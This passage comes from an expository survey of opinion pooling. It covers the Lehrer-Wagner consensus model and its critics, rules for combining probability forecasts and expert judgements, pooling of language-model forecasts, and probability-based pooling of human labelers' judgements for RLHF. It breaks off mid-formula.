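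In *Rationality as weighted averaging*, Lehrer (1983) had already appealed to the theorem that derives linear pooling from axioms. But the theorem can persuade only someone who accepts the axiom of eventwise independence, and Ada can respect Ben without accepting that axiom.

### Refusing to average

Lehrer and Wagner also argued that a member who refuses to average is in effect giving everyone else a weight of zero. Martini and colleagues think this begs the question, since only someone who already accepts the model has to describe a refusal that way. Ada might say that she respects Ben but needs independent evidence that she, rather than Ben, made a mistake.

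Bradley shows how to work out a weight from the way a person responds to someone else's opinion. Suppose Ada is at 0.2 and would move to 0.26 on hearing that Ben is at 0.5. Ben's weight is the fraction of the distance she would move:

(0.26 − 0.2) / (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.2.

On this measure, Ben's weight is zero only if Ada thinks that what he says has no connection with the truth. This supports Lehrer, because if she thinks Ben's opinion contains any information she hasn't already used, she should normally adjust her own. But she can give him zero weight without being dogmatic, for example if she has gone through his calculation and found that he used the wrong tide table.

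The measure also causes trouble at the other end of the scale. Suppose Ada and Ben agree about the wall until Ben inspects it. If Ada trusts his eyesight, she should adopt his new probability, giving him a weight of 1 and herself 0. She does this because Ben has seen more, not because she thinks her own judgement is worthless. Bradley adds that if Ada thinks Ben is biased, his opinion may rightly move her in the opposite direction. His weight would then be negative, which Lehrer and Wagner don't allow.

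### The evidence behind the opinions

Also in 1985, Davis Baird raised another objection in a paper titled *Lehrer/Wagner consensual probabilities do not adequately summarize the available information*. An example of Bradley's supports it. Suppose Ada has seen that the wall is cracked, Ben has seen that the pump is broken, and each knows the other has made an inspection.

| | Both faults | Only the wall cracked | Only the pump broken | Neither |
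|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Average, with weight w for Ada | 0.3 | 0.7w | 0.7(1 − w) | 0 |
| What both should believe | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ada can tell from Ben's numbers that he is certain the pump is broken, and Ben can tell from hers that she is certain the wall has a fault. Both should therefore conclude that there are two faults. But each of them gave that a probability of 0.3, so any weighted average of the two is also 0.3.

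Lehrer and Wagner can answer that averaging should come after a thorough discussion, in which Ada and Ben would have told each other what they saw. In his 1983 paper, Lehrer presents averaging as a way to combine everything people know, including what they can't state as evidence. A group seems to need a formula most for this unstated knowledge, since its members can share the rest in discussion.

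However, averaging also does badly with evidence that people can't state, such as the juror's impression of the defendant's smile. If two jurors have separate impressions of this kind and both move up to 0.9, averaging leaves them at 0.9 when they should go higher. Discussion can't correct this if they can't put their impressions into words.

Bradley concludes more broadly that we should judge methods of aggregation with deliberation in mind. Theorists of aggregation usually take people's opinions as given, assuming that any discussion is over. But when members announce their opinions, they give one another new evidence, and a rational person uses all the evidence she has. Their opinions may then change, and the group then has a new aggregation problem. Bradley thinks it would be surprising if a pooling rule always gave the same answer before and after this learning.

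The argument also implies that a rule for use after deliberation doesn't have to work for every combination of opinions. Ada and Ben could hold the opinions in the table before the meeting, but they couldn't both still hold them after hearing and understanding each other's. Even so, Bradley points out that people who respond to one another's reports by Bayesian updating may never converge, so rationality alone doesn't oblige them to reach a consensus.

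### Leaving the question open

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas wanted people to reach consensus by argument. If they get stuck, they can move to a "metatheoretical" stage, where they argue about the concepts and standards behind their earlier arguments. For example, if Ada relies on the record of past storms and Cleo on a model of rising seas, they can argue about which is the better guide to the next ten years.

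Braaten's *Rational Consensual Procedure* (1987) defends Habermas against Lehrer and Wagner with a dilemma. If averaging replaces the metatheoretical stage of discussion, the group hasn't used all the available information, so its members aren't committed to the average. If the group has been through that stage and still disagrees, the circumstances in which the discussion stopped don't support averaging. The members should then treat the question as unresolved until they have more information.

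The town may need a decision before the experts finish arguing, but a deadline justifies only a compromise. It doesn't give Ada a reason to believe the number the panel reports.

The panel could also report its disagreement. Stewart and Quintana, in *Probabilistic opinion pooling with imprecise probabilities*, question the assumption that a group's opinion has to be a single probability assignment. They draw on Levi's *Consensus as shared agreement and outcome of inquiry* (1985), another of the *Synthese* papers, and show that one method that produces a set of probability assignments meets several central axioms that no standard pooling rule meets together, except trivially. The engineers might then report a range from 0.2 to 0.8. This would show their disagreement, which 0.529 does not, but it would be less useful to the mayor. Her threshold for building lies inside that range, so she would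 need another rule to decide.

### What a respect weight measures

Several of these disputes depend on what it means for Ada to give Ben a weight of 0.3. *Allocating the weights in the linear opinion pool* (Genest and McConway, 1990) already reviewed a number of interpretations.

If the weight is the probability that Ben is right, averaging follows from the rules of probability. Suppose Ada is sure that one of the engineers has the figure a fully informed person would give, and thinks the chances are 0.5 that it is hers, 0.3 that it is Ben's and 0.2 that it is Cleo's. Her probability should then be 0.41, the result of the first round. But she would rarely have good reason to be sure that one of them has the right figure. All three may have overlooked the same weakness in the wall, in which case the fully informed figure could be above 0.8.

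Romeijn (2020), in *An Interpretation of Weights in Linear Opinion Pooling*, links the weights to Condorcet's jury theorem, which states that if jurors judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a large enough jury is almost certain to be right. Romeijn shows that linear pooling can represent a Bayesian update on other people's opinions. Under certain modelling assumptions, the weights equal a quantity from the jury theorem called truth-conduciveness, which concerns how reliable people's judgements are. Romeijn suggests using this link to find the weights. The link gives them a clear epistemic meaning, but only for groups that fit the assumptions.

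The weight Ben should get also depends on whether his opinion is independent of other people's. When the mayor in an earlier example heard Ada's 0.8, she moved from 0.3 to 0.46, so by Bradley's measure she gave Ada a weight of 0.32. If Ben's 0.8 was independent of Ada's, it raised their combined weight to 0.66, but if he had copied her, it added nothing. Ben was equally reliable in both cases. Bradley accepts that people could consider this dependence when they choose their weights, but he objects that Lehrer and Wagner's model doesn't represent it, and a member who weights her colleagues one at a time may easily miss it.

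In *A Pragmatic Argument against Equal Weighting*, Nissan-Rozen and Spectre test the weights by asking who should make a decision. Suppose Ada gives Ben at least as much weight as herself, and someone offers her a bet with positive expected utility. Nissan-Rozen and Spectre argue that she should be willing to let Ben decide whether she takes the bet, in return for a sure payment, provided that he is rational and has her interests at heart. They show that linear pooling can't satisfy this condition.

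A conflict might arise if Ada gives an event a probability of 0.6 and Ben gives it 0.45. Ada would accept an even-money bet on the event, and Ben would refuse it. Their equal-weight average is 0.525. A defender of averaging could reply that the average draws on two people's judgement, while Ben's opinion draws on only one person's. Ada may think Ben is her equal and still prefer the average to his opinion alone.

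A weight could instead be a share of influence, as in French's model, but then the averaging doesn't show how Ada ought to change her opinion. Even if everyone takes respect to mean reliability, they may be poor judges of it. Martini and colleagues cite Roger Cooke's work on expert judgement as evidence that people's perceived expertise usually doesn't correlate positively with their performance.

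### Using the same respect again

After the first round, Ada's probability is 0.41, and she has already used her weights. Before the second round, she learns only that Ben stayed where he was and Cleo came down to 0.65. Martini and colleagues ask why this should matter to her, since it shows how far other people influenced Cleo but gives her no new information about the wall.

Ada can sometimes learn something from a colleague's change of mind, as when Ben knows Cleo's record and she doesn't. But under this method she makes the same revision whether or not she already had that information. In the limit, the weight on her own original opinion falls from 0.5 to 5/21, or about 0.24. If she had already considered how Ben and Cleo rated everyone when she chose her weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the later rounds count those ratings again.

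The extended model avoids this by using each round for a different level of expertise. Martini and colleagues reply that nobody can keep track of many such levels. They also think our judgements become less reliable at higher levels, so those levels should count for less.

But if the higher levels count for less, there may be no consensus. Members can reduce the influence of these levels by keeping more weight for themselves in each round, but two people who do this may never agree, as in the earlier example of shrinking weights.

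Lehrer and Wagner also argue that a rational consensus should use weights that don't change when the group takes second-order expertise into account. The consensual weights meet this condition because πW = π. Martini and colleagues question the condition because it treats Ada's respect for Ben as a judge of storms as if it were also her respect for him as a judge of Cleo. It may also assume an agreement about weights that the method was supposed to produce.

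### Matters of taste

Martini and colleagues don't consider these criticisms decisive, but they conclude that the model faces serious difficulties in disputes about facts. They think the model works better when there is no fact to get right, such as when friends choose a restaurant or disagree about whether Pinot Noir is better than Merlot.

They suggest that in such a dispute, a weight can measure how much someone cares about satisfying another person. It is natural to give a guest speaker extra weight when choosing where to have dinner, even if she knows nothing about the local restaurants. Repeating the averaging also makes more sense, because the friends still want to agree when one round hasn't settled the dispute.

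Suppose Eva wants to spend 60 on dinner and Tom wants to spend 20. Tom gives their two preferences equal weight, but Eva gives her own 0.9 and Tom's 0.1. Repeated averaging gives Eva's preference a consensual weight of 5/6, so they spend about 53. If she had also weighted the two equally, they would have spent 40. According to Martini and colleagues, Tom can accept a result like this because he has discovered that Eva's preference is stronger than his.

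He may have discovered only that she doesn't care much what he wants. Martini and colleagues anticipate this objection with a vegan whose friends have to choose a restaurant that suits her. We could say that she has a very strong preference or that she won't compromise, and they claim that we could never tell which by observing her. That seems plausible for a single dinner. Over a year of dinners, films and holidays, though, her friends could see whether she insists only on food or on everything. If she insists on everything, they would have a good reason to stop adjusting their preferences to hers.

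The weights also have to suit what the numbers measure. Eva's 60 is the amount she would like to spend. It doesn't show how much she would mind spending less, so the weights can account for that. If the friends average utilities instead, her numbers already reflect the strength of her preference, and giving her a larger weight because she feels strongly would count it twice.

Bradley's account of how people learn from one another's preferences makes it harder to separate facts from tastes. Suppose Alice has ranked some restaurants. Bob might change his own ranking because he wants to take her somewhere she likes, which is the kind of concern Martini and colleagues have in mind. But if he knows that Alice cares only about price, he may use her ranking to estimate what each restaurant charges. He is then treating her preferences as evidence about a fact, and all the problems with double counting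 return. Or he may adopt her ranking because he admires her taste.

Many disputes are mixed in this way. In an example from Martini and colleagues, a committee making an academic appointment may disagree both about how good the candidates are and about which research areas matter most. They recommend separating the two parts where possible, but admit that this is difficult in practice.

When the method is applied to preferences, it is an alternative to voting. *Some properties of the Lehrer-Wagner method for reaching rational consensus* (Nurmi 1985) examines several problems about its behaviour, some suggested by Wagner. One standard test for a voting method is whether it selects any option that a majority prefers to every other. Averaging can fail this test. Suppose two friends value a Thai restaurant at 6 and a Dutch one at 5, while a third values the Thai one at 0 and the Dutch one at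 10. With equal weights, the Dutch restaurant wins by 6.7 to 4, although two of the three friends prefer the Thai one.

A supporter of averaging could call that a merit, since the third friend cares much more. But she may have exaggerated to get her way. If she really values the two restaurants at 5 and 6, honest numbers would have given the Thai restaurant the win by 5.7 to 5.3. Lehrer and Wagner require members to be honest about their weights too. In a passage that Martini quotes, they call it unacceptable to use weights that represent "an egoistic attempt to manipulate social decision making". Such honesty is a lot to ask of a committee whose members have interests at stake. Voting doesn't avoid the problem, since Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that every non-dictatorial voting method that can elect any of three or more options is open to manipulation.

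### Urban open spaces in California

That worry affected a practical application of the model. Helen Regan, Mark Colyvan and Lisa Markovchick-Nicholls (2006) adapted it for a Californian conservation project that was choosing criteria for selecting urban open spaces. As Martini describes it, the group had to agree on weights for criteria such as contributing to biodiversity, providing recreation and reducing environmental risk, and each criterion's weight would determine its position in a decision tree.

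Regan and her colleagues didn't ask the members how much they respected one another. The group seems to have been too large for everyone to assess everyone else, and some members might have chosen their weights strategically. Members might also have been reluctant to put numbers on their respect, and doing so could have caused "rifts and ill feelings within the group".

They therefore calculated the respect weights from the members' opinions about the criteria. If members i and k give a criterion the values pᵢ and pₖ, their closeness is

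1 − |pᵢ − pₖ|.

Member i's weight for member k is i's closeness to k divided by the sum of i's closeness to every member, including herself. Her closeness to herself is always 1. Members with similar opinions therefore give each other more weight, and no member gives anyone else more weight than she gives herself.

Here is how the formula works for three imaginary members.

| | Biodiversity | Recreation | Environmental risk | Total |
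|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Member 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Member 3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Plain average | 0.333 | 0.400 | 0.267 | 1 |
| Consensus from closeness | 0.309 | 0.364 | 0.243 | 0.916 |

On biodiversity, member 1 has a closeness of 1 to herself, 0.9 to member 2 and 0.4 to member 3. She divides these by their sum, 2.3, to get weights of 0.43, 0.39 and 0.17. The corresponding sums for members 2 and 3 are 2.4 and 1.9. Because closeness is mutual, the consensual weights are proportional to these three sums, so the consensus is (2.3 × 0.1 + 2.4 × 0.2 + 1.9 × 0.7) / 6.6 = 0.309. This is below the plain average because member 3, who is furthest from the others, has the smallest weight.

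The formula makes exaggeration less effective but doesn't prevent it. If member 3 claims to care only about biodiversity and gives it 1, the consensus value for biodiversity rises from 0.309 to 0.356, whereas the plain average would rise from 0.333 to 0.433. Because the members' weights differ from one criterion to the next, the results in the last row no longer sum to one, and the group would have to rescale them.

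The case shows that a group can use repeated averaging without the embarrassment of grading its members. But closeness of opinion is a poor measure of respect. Member 1 might consider member 3 the best ecologist in the group, and the formula would still give him the smallest of her three weights because his opinion is furthest from hers. Unless the weights reflect the members' actual respect for one another, Lehrer and Wagner can't argue that consistency commits the members to the result.

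The case is also weak evidence that the model suits disputes about values. Martini and colleagues cite it to support that use, but Martini's own account treats the problem as partly scientific, since whether a park contributes to biodiversity isn't a matter of taste. The calculation produces weights for criteria, and somebody still has to judge how well each site meets them. It also doesn't test whether the members have changed their minds, because it needs only their original opinions and would give the same "consensus" even if they all rejected the result.

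## Which pooling rules forecast best

The town can't judge the panel's 0.529 probability that a storm will overtop the sea wall within ten years from that one outcome, since either result is compatible with it. But if the town pools opinions about hundreds of events, it can compare each rule's probabilities with what happened and choose the rule with the best record.

### Calibration, sharpness and scoring rules

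*Verifying probabilistic forecasts* (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2004) defines a forecaster as calibrated if the events to which she gives probability p happen with relative frequency p. Of a hundred events to which she gives 0.7, about seventy should happen. Calibration alone doesn't make her useful. If floods come in one winter out of ten, a forecaster who says 0.1 every autumn is calibrated but can't tell the town when to put out sandbags. Forecasts should also be sharp, which means giving narrower ranges than a naive forecast would for a quantity such as the height of a tide, or probabilities closer to 0 or 1 for a yes-or-no event.

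A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a single number that reflects both qualities. The quadratic score, or Brier score, is the squared difference from which Lehrer and Wagner derive weights for forecasters with a track record. The logarithmic score, written here as a penalty, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. Lower numbers are better for both. For a forecast of 0.7, they are:

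| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.3² = 0.09 | 0.7² = 0.49 |
| Logarithmic | −ln 0.7 = 0.36 | −ln 0.3 = 1.20 |

Both rules are proper, which means that a forecaster minimises her expected penalty by reporting what she believes. If she believes 0.7 and reports 0.7, her expected quadratic penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she reports 0.9 instead, it is 0.25. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not a proper score, because she would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and only 0.3 for reporting 1.

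The quadratic and logarithmic scores differ most on rare events. If one forecaster gives a flood a probability of 0.01, another gives it 0.001, and the flood happens, their quadratic penalties are almost the same, 0.980 and 0.998, but their logarithmic penalties are 4.6 and 6.9.

### Why averages are too cautious

An equal-weight average of calibrated forecasts can be underconfident. Suppose floods come in half of all winters. Ada reads a tide gauge and puts the probability of a flood at 0.8 before half the winters and 0.2 before the others, and she is calibrated. Ben knows nothing about the tides and always says 0.5, so he is calibrated too. Their average is 0.65 when Ada says 0.8 and 0.35 when she says 0.2, but floods come in 80% of the first group of winters and 20% of the second.

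Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that this is general. Any weighted average of distinct calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated and lacks sharpness, unless one forecast has all the weight. A short calculation shows why. Let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, let p̄ be the weighted average of the forecasts pᵢ, and let E stand for the long-run average. If forecaster i is calibrated, then E[pᵢY] = E[pᵢ²]. Adding these up with the weights gives

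E[p̄Y] = w₁E[p₁²] + ... + wₙE[pₙ²] > E[p̄²],

because the square of an average is smaller than the average of the squares whenever the numbers differ. A calibrated pool would have E[p̄Y] = E[p̄²]. The inequality also gives the direction of the error, since it means that the outcomes vary with the pool more strongly than the pool's own probabilities suggest.

In this example the town could solve the problem by giving Ada all the weight, but that no longer works if Ben has his own gauge that is as good as Ada's and makes independent errors. Floods then come 94% of the time when both say 0.8, and no choice of weights can produce that figure, as with the climate panel's separate evidence.

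Ranjan and Gneiting's correction is to take the linear pool and pass the result through a curve:

P = B(w₁p₁ + ... + wₙpₙ),

where B is the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution with two adjustable parameters, α and β. If both equal 1, the curve is a straight line and the pool doesn't change. If they are equal and greater than 1, then, as the review *Forecast combinations* (2022) explains, the curve raises probabilities above one half and lowers those below it. When both are the same whole number, B(x) is the probability that a majority of 2α − 1 independent jurors are right if each is right with probability x. With α = β = 4, that means a majority of seven. This turns 0.65 into 0.80 and 0.35 into 0.20, exactly what Ada and the uninformed Ben needed.

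A group has to estimate α, β and the weights from past forecasts, so the method is little help to a panel with records of only three floods. According to *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025), the method remains less common than ordinary linear pooling.

Part of the reason may be that linear pooling often works better than the theorem suggests. Gneiting and Ranjan (2013), in *Combining predictive distributions*, extended the result to forecasts of quantities and showed that averaging tends to widen distributions relative to the forecast errors. If the members' distributions are about the right width, their average is too wide. But in many applications they are too narrow, and averaging partly corrects this overconfidence.

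Meteorologists who found that pooled weather forecasts were too wide tried another remedy, multiplying the spread of each member's distribution by a constant before averaging. In one study, the best constants ranged from 0.65 to 1.03, so some forecasts needed to be about a third narrower and others needed almost no change. *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* (2014) instead proposes discarding the forecasts with the highest and lowest means, because the pool becomes more underconfident as the members' means spread out.

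### Extremizing

Extremizing means moving a pooled probability away from one half. This can be done with the beta curve or by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. Ville Satopää and his colleagues take the geometric mean of the forecasters' odds and raise it to a power that they fit to past data. According to the forum post *Aggregating forecasts*, their estimator had better quadratic scores on real forecasts than the mean, the median, the logarithmic pool and the beta-transformed pool, although the data didn't fit the statistical assumptions from which they derived it.

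For Ada and Ben with their two independent gauges, the right power is 2. When both say 0.8, the geometric mean of their odds is 4, and squaring it gives odds of 16, or a probability of about 0.94. When one says 0.8 and the other 0.2, the geometric mean and its square are both 1, which correctly gives a probability of 0.5. For two people, squaring the geometric mean of the odds is equivalent to multiplicative pooling with a prior of one half.

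In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) cite two reasons for extremizing from an earlier paper by Baron and others. One is that the forecasters' information is partly independent. The other is that the ends of the probability scale squeeze individual forecasts together. A person whose honest estimate is 0.98 can err much further downwards than upwards.

Extremizing makes forecasts worse when the reasons for it are absent, as when Ada and Ben read the same gauge, or when the forecasters are overconfident. Suppose the first Ada, whose colleague always says 0.5, had said 0.95 and 0.05 instead of her calibrated 0.8 and 0.2. When she said 0.95, the average would be 0.725, already close to the true 80%, and the beta curve with α = β = 4 would push it to 0.90.

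A subtler failure occurs when events are rare. Suppose a flood has a prior probability of 0.1, and independent evidence has led Ada and Ben each to raise it to 0.3. Their combined evidence supports a probability of about 0.62, but squaring the odds lowers the panel's probability to 0.16, because squaring moves any probability below one half closer to zero. The panel should have moved away from the prior, and one half is a good substitute for the prior only if about half of the events in question happen. A group that fits the power to election data and then uses it for earthquakes could forecast worse than if it had used the unadjusted average.

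### Matching the pooling rule to the score

In *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden show that each proper scoring rule has a corresponding pooling rule. The quadratic score corresponds to linear pooling and the logarithmic score to geometric pooling.

The link is easiest to see for the quadratic score. If p̄ is the linear pool and y is the outcome, 0 or 1, then

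(p̄ − y)² = Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − y)² − Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − p̄)².

The first sum is the average of the members' penalties. The second measures how much they disagree, and it doesn't depend on the outcome. So p̄ beats the members' average penalty by the same amount whatever happens. Any other forecast would do better than p̄ for one outcome and worse for the other, so its gain over that average in its worse case would be smaller than p̄'s.

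In Neyman and Roughgarden's opening example, three weather models give a hurricane a 10%, 25% and 70% chance of hitting Miami. With equal weights, the linear pool is 35% and the geometric pool is about 31%. The table shows how much lower each pool's penalty is than the average penalty of the three models.

| | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic score, hurricane hits | 0.065 | 0.007 |
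| Quadratic score, hurricane misses | 0.065 | 0.094 |
| Logarithmic score, hurricane hits | 0.299 | 0.166 |
| Logarithmic score, hurricane misses | 0.102 | 0.166 |

The theorem guarantees that a group using the matching rule always scores at least as well as it would on average by picking a member's forecast at random in proportion to the weights, and better if the members disagree. No other forecast guarantees a larger improvement. But the group may still do much worse than its best member. If the hurricane hits, the model that said 70% has a quadratic penalty of 0.09, and the linear pool has one of 0.42. The guarantee also does not cover calibration, so it holds even though the linear pool is underconfident.

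The choice of rule then depends on which mistakes matter. Neyman and Roughgarden suggest the logarithmic score for hurricanes, because a 0.1% chance and a 1% chance may call for different preparations. If a well-informed model gives 0.1% and a poorly informed one gives 20%, linear pooling gives about 10% and geometric pooling 1.6%. A campaign consultant looking for close races has little need to distinguish between such small probabilities, so the quadratic score and linear pooling suit her better.

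They also offer a way to find the weights. If the pooling rule matches the score, and the score meets a condition that the quadratic score satisfies, a group can adjust its weights slightly after each outcome in the direction that would have improved its score. Over T forecasts, its total penalty exceeds that of the best fixed weights by at most a constant times √T. Quadrupling the number of forecasts therefore halves the guaranteed limit on the average excess penalty per forecast. The theorem requires a bounded score, which excludes the logarithmic score because that score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigned zero probability to something that happened.

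### Weighting experts by their performance

The most extensive evidence on weights comes from Roger Cooke's "classical model", which analysts have used for nuclear safety, volcanoes and food-borne disease. The analyst first asks the experts about quantities from their own field whose true values she knows or will soon learn. General-knowledge questions are unsuitable, because an early study found that experts' performance on them didn't predict how well they did in their own subject.

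The analyst then scores each expert for statistical accuracy, which is roughly the probability that a calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. Suppose Ben gives ten ranges, is 90% sure of each, and five of them miss the true value. A calibrated expert would miss five or more with a probability of 0.0016. The analyst multiplies the accuracy score by a measure of informativeness, which rewards narrow ranges, and sets the weights in proportion to the product. Experts whose accuracy falls below a cut-off get no weight. Accuracy has the most influence on the weights, because it can vary by a factor of thousands. If Ada has an accuracy of 0.5 and an informativeness of 1.2, and Ben has 0.005 and 3, their products are 0.6 and 0.015, so Ada gets about 98% of the weight even without a cut-off.

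Of the 320 experts in 33 professional studies carried out after 2006, 227 had an accuracy score below 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting a statistical hypothesis. Performance weights produced the best combined score in 26 of the studies and equal weights in 3.

Those figures overstate the advantage of performance weights, because the analysts used the same questions to set the weights and to judge the results. The decision analyst Robert Clemen raised this objection in 2008, asking whether the advantage would hold on new questions. Supporters of Cooke's method later set the weights on some of the questions and tested them on the rest, using every possible split. Performance weights lost some of their statistical accuracy but still beat equal weights overall. This answers much of the objection, but practitioners of the method produced nearly all the data, and the tests cover only questions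 with known answers. Analysts rarely learn in time whether the experts were right about the quantities the study was meant to estimate.

Performance weighting and equal weighting are both linear pooling, so comparing them tests only the weights. The studies also tested a rule that averages the experts' quantiles instead of their probabilities. If one expert is almost sure that the tide will be between 1.8 and 2.2 metres and another that it will be between 3.8 and 4.2, averaging the ends of their ranges gives 2.8 to 3.2 metres, whereas linear pooling keeps both ranges. Of the 33 studies, the quantile rule had the best combined score in 4, but its accuracy score was below 0.05 in 18. When experts are this overconfident, a rule that keeps their ranges narrow is dangerous, as Gneiting and Ranjan's result suggests.

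Martini and colleagues cited Cooke's work as evidence against respect weights. In the few studies where experts rated one another, the group's rankings correlated negatively with performance. Weights based on how often other scientists cited an expert did about as well as equal weights.

### People and language models

In a 2026 tournament, people and language models judged new business ventures before anybody knew how the ventures would do. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports that pooling rarely improved on the best single evaluator. Combining the best person with the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave a correlation of 0.67 with the outcomes, lower than the model achieved alone. Combinations of the top three models, of all twenty models, of the people, and of all the evaluators together also did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone.

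The tournament is better evidence about weights than about linear or geometric pooling, which it doesn't test because it used rankings and scores rather than probabilities. The researchers tried four standard ways of combining evaluators and got much the same result each time. Accuracy often fell when they included weaker evaluators. Still, the best evaluator is a harsh standard, because nobody can be sure in advance who that will be.

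Peng and colleagues tested the pooling of probabilities directly, with data from ForecastBench, which collects forecasts about unresolved questions and scores them once the answers are known. They sorted 70 language-model forecasters into 16 overlapping groups, each with more than 1,000 yes-or-no questions that all its members had answered. In each group they set aside the most accurate model and tested whether pairs of the weaker models, 1,121 pairs in all, could match it when pooled. They fitted the weights on about half of the questions and computed quadratic scores on the other half. They use "log-odds pooling" to mean geometric pooling with weights that need not sum to one.

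| Share of pairs that matched or beat the best model | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pooling | 6.2% | 28.1% |
| Log-odds pooling | 4.6% | 7.5% |

With equal weights, the choice of pooling rule made little difference. Fitting the weights mattered much more, particularly for linear pooling. Pooling two models also did better when compared with those two than when compared with the best model. The fitted linear pool was at least as accurate as both of its members in 95.7% of pairs, compared with 65.7% for the plain average.

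The gap between the two fitted rules is hard to interpret because Peng and colleagues didn't require the linear weights to sum to one either. Suppose the fitted weights are 0.4 and 0.4. When both models give a question 0.5, the pool gives "yes" a probability of 0.4. If the question were worded the other way round, the same weights would give the opposite answer 0.4 too. The two probabilities add up to only 0.8, so this is not linear pooling in Stone's sense. The fitted linear rule can correct models that assign too much probability to "yes", whereas log-odds pooling leaves two forecasts of 0.5 at 0.5 whatever the weights. Part of the 28.1% may therefore come from removing a shared bias. However, Peng and colleagues ran a control experiment and concluded that recalibrating the models one at a time can't generally explain the gains.

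Peng and colleagues also report that in 11 of the 16 groups at least one linear pair matched the best model. But a group has about 70 pairs on average, and the successful ones were identified only from the test results, so the 28.1% is a better guide for somebody choosing a pair beforehand. Even that figure may be a little high, because the main experiment divided the questions at random, and closely related parts of one question could fall on both sides of the split.

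Adding more models helped very little. The number of successful groups rose from 11 to 12 with three models and returned to 11 with four or five. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) explains that the gain from pooling depends on how different the models' errors are as well as on their skill, so a weaker model can help more than a stronger one that repeats the others' mistakes. Suppose a model's estimates of a tide have an error variance of 1. Averaging them with an equally good model's estimates reduces the variance only to 0.95 if the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging them with the estimates of a worse model, whose errors have a variance of 1.7 but are uncorrelated with the first model's, reduces it to about 0.68.

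## Pooling probability judgements from human labelers

Companies that train AI models also collect many people's judgements, often about which of two answers is better. Unlike the town's flood forecast, which can be scored once the winter is over, these judgements can't be checked against a later event. In 2024 Park and colleagues proposed collecting them as probabilities and pooling them. They present pooling as a way to avoid Arrow's theorem.

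### How RLHF uses people's choices

Suppose the town wants a chatbot that answers residents' questions about floods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chatbot writes two answers to the same question, and a labeler picks the better one. The developer uses thousands of these choices to fit a reward model, a program that gives any answer a number called its reward. The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers get higher rewards, usually while limiting how much its behaviour can change.

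The usual way to get from choices to rewards is the Bradley-Terry model, which *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes. It assumes that people choose answer a over answer b with probability

exp(R(a)) / (exp(R(a)) + exp(R(b))),

where R(a) and R(b) are the rewards. If people choose a nine times out of ten, a's reward is ln 9, or about 2.2, higher than b's.

This model assigns each answer a single reward, as if one person had made all the choices. Suppose Ada would choose answer *a* 90% of the time and Ben would choose it 50% of the time. If the developer assigns each comparison to one of them at random, *a* wins 70% of the time, which is the linear pool of 0.9 and 0.5. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) uses the same average to describe annotators drawn at random from a population. So ordinary RLHF already does a kind of linear pooling, although the labelers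 never state probabilities.

### A family of pooling rules

In the proposal by Park and colleagues, each labeler divides a probability of 1 among the possible answers. If N labelers report the opinions P₁, ..., P_N, the pooled probability of answer a is

P(a) = c × [(P₁(a)^α + ... + P_N(a)^α) / N]^(1/α),

where c rescales the results to sum to one and the developer chooses the number α. Setting α to 1 gives linear pooling with equal weights. The formula has no value at α = 0, but it approaches geometric pooling as α approaches 0, so Park and colleagues use geometric pooling there. As α falls towards minus infinity, the rule takes the lowest probability that anyone gives each answer and rescales.

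Suppose Ada likes short answers and Ben likes long ones.

| | Short answer | Medium answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Ben | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Linear pooling (α = 1) | 0.325 | 0.35 | 0.325 |
| Geometric pooling (α = 0) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Lowest probability (α → −∞) | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.11 |

Lower values of α favour the answer that no labeler considers very unlikely. They also give each labeler more power to block an answer, and when α is zero or negative, any labeler can veto an answer by assigning it a probability of zero.

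### What a labeler's 0.9 could mean

If Ada reports 0.9 for the first of two answers, she may mean that she is 90% sure it is better, that she would choose it nine times out of ten, or that she likes it much more than the other. The right way to pool her report depends on which she means.

A belief must be about a matter of fact, such as whether a structural engineer would approve of the answer. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) collected probability judgements from 328 participants, who read pairs of statements and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the second was, given the first. If separate evidence has raised Ada's and Ben's probabilities to 0.9, every rule in the family leaves the group's probability at 0.9. This is the same problem the climate panel had.

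If each number is the probability that a labeler would choose an answer, linear pooling gives the probability that a labeler picked at random would choose it. But this probability does not measure how much the choice matters. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example with two pairs of answers. In the first pair, the answers are the same except that one contains an obvious spelling error. In the second, one answer gives accurate health information and the other is dangerously wrong. People would choose the better answer nearly every time in both pairs, so the Bradley-Terry model treats the two improvements as equally large.

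Asking labelers for probabilities doesn't solve this problem. Ada's probabilities must add up to one on every question, whether it concerns a misplaced comma or a risk to somebody's life, and she would put nearly all of the probability on the better answer in both cases. If she instead uses the numbers to show how strongly she likes each answer, they are shares of support, and pooling them compares strength of preference between people, which Arrow rejected.

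### Training with pooled opinions

Park and colleagues give an algorithm, POP-DPO, for training a model on pooled opinions. The second half of its name stands for direct preference optimisation, a method that adjusts the language model without fitting a separate reward model. It counts an answer's reward as

β × ln(π(a) / π₀(a)),

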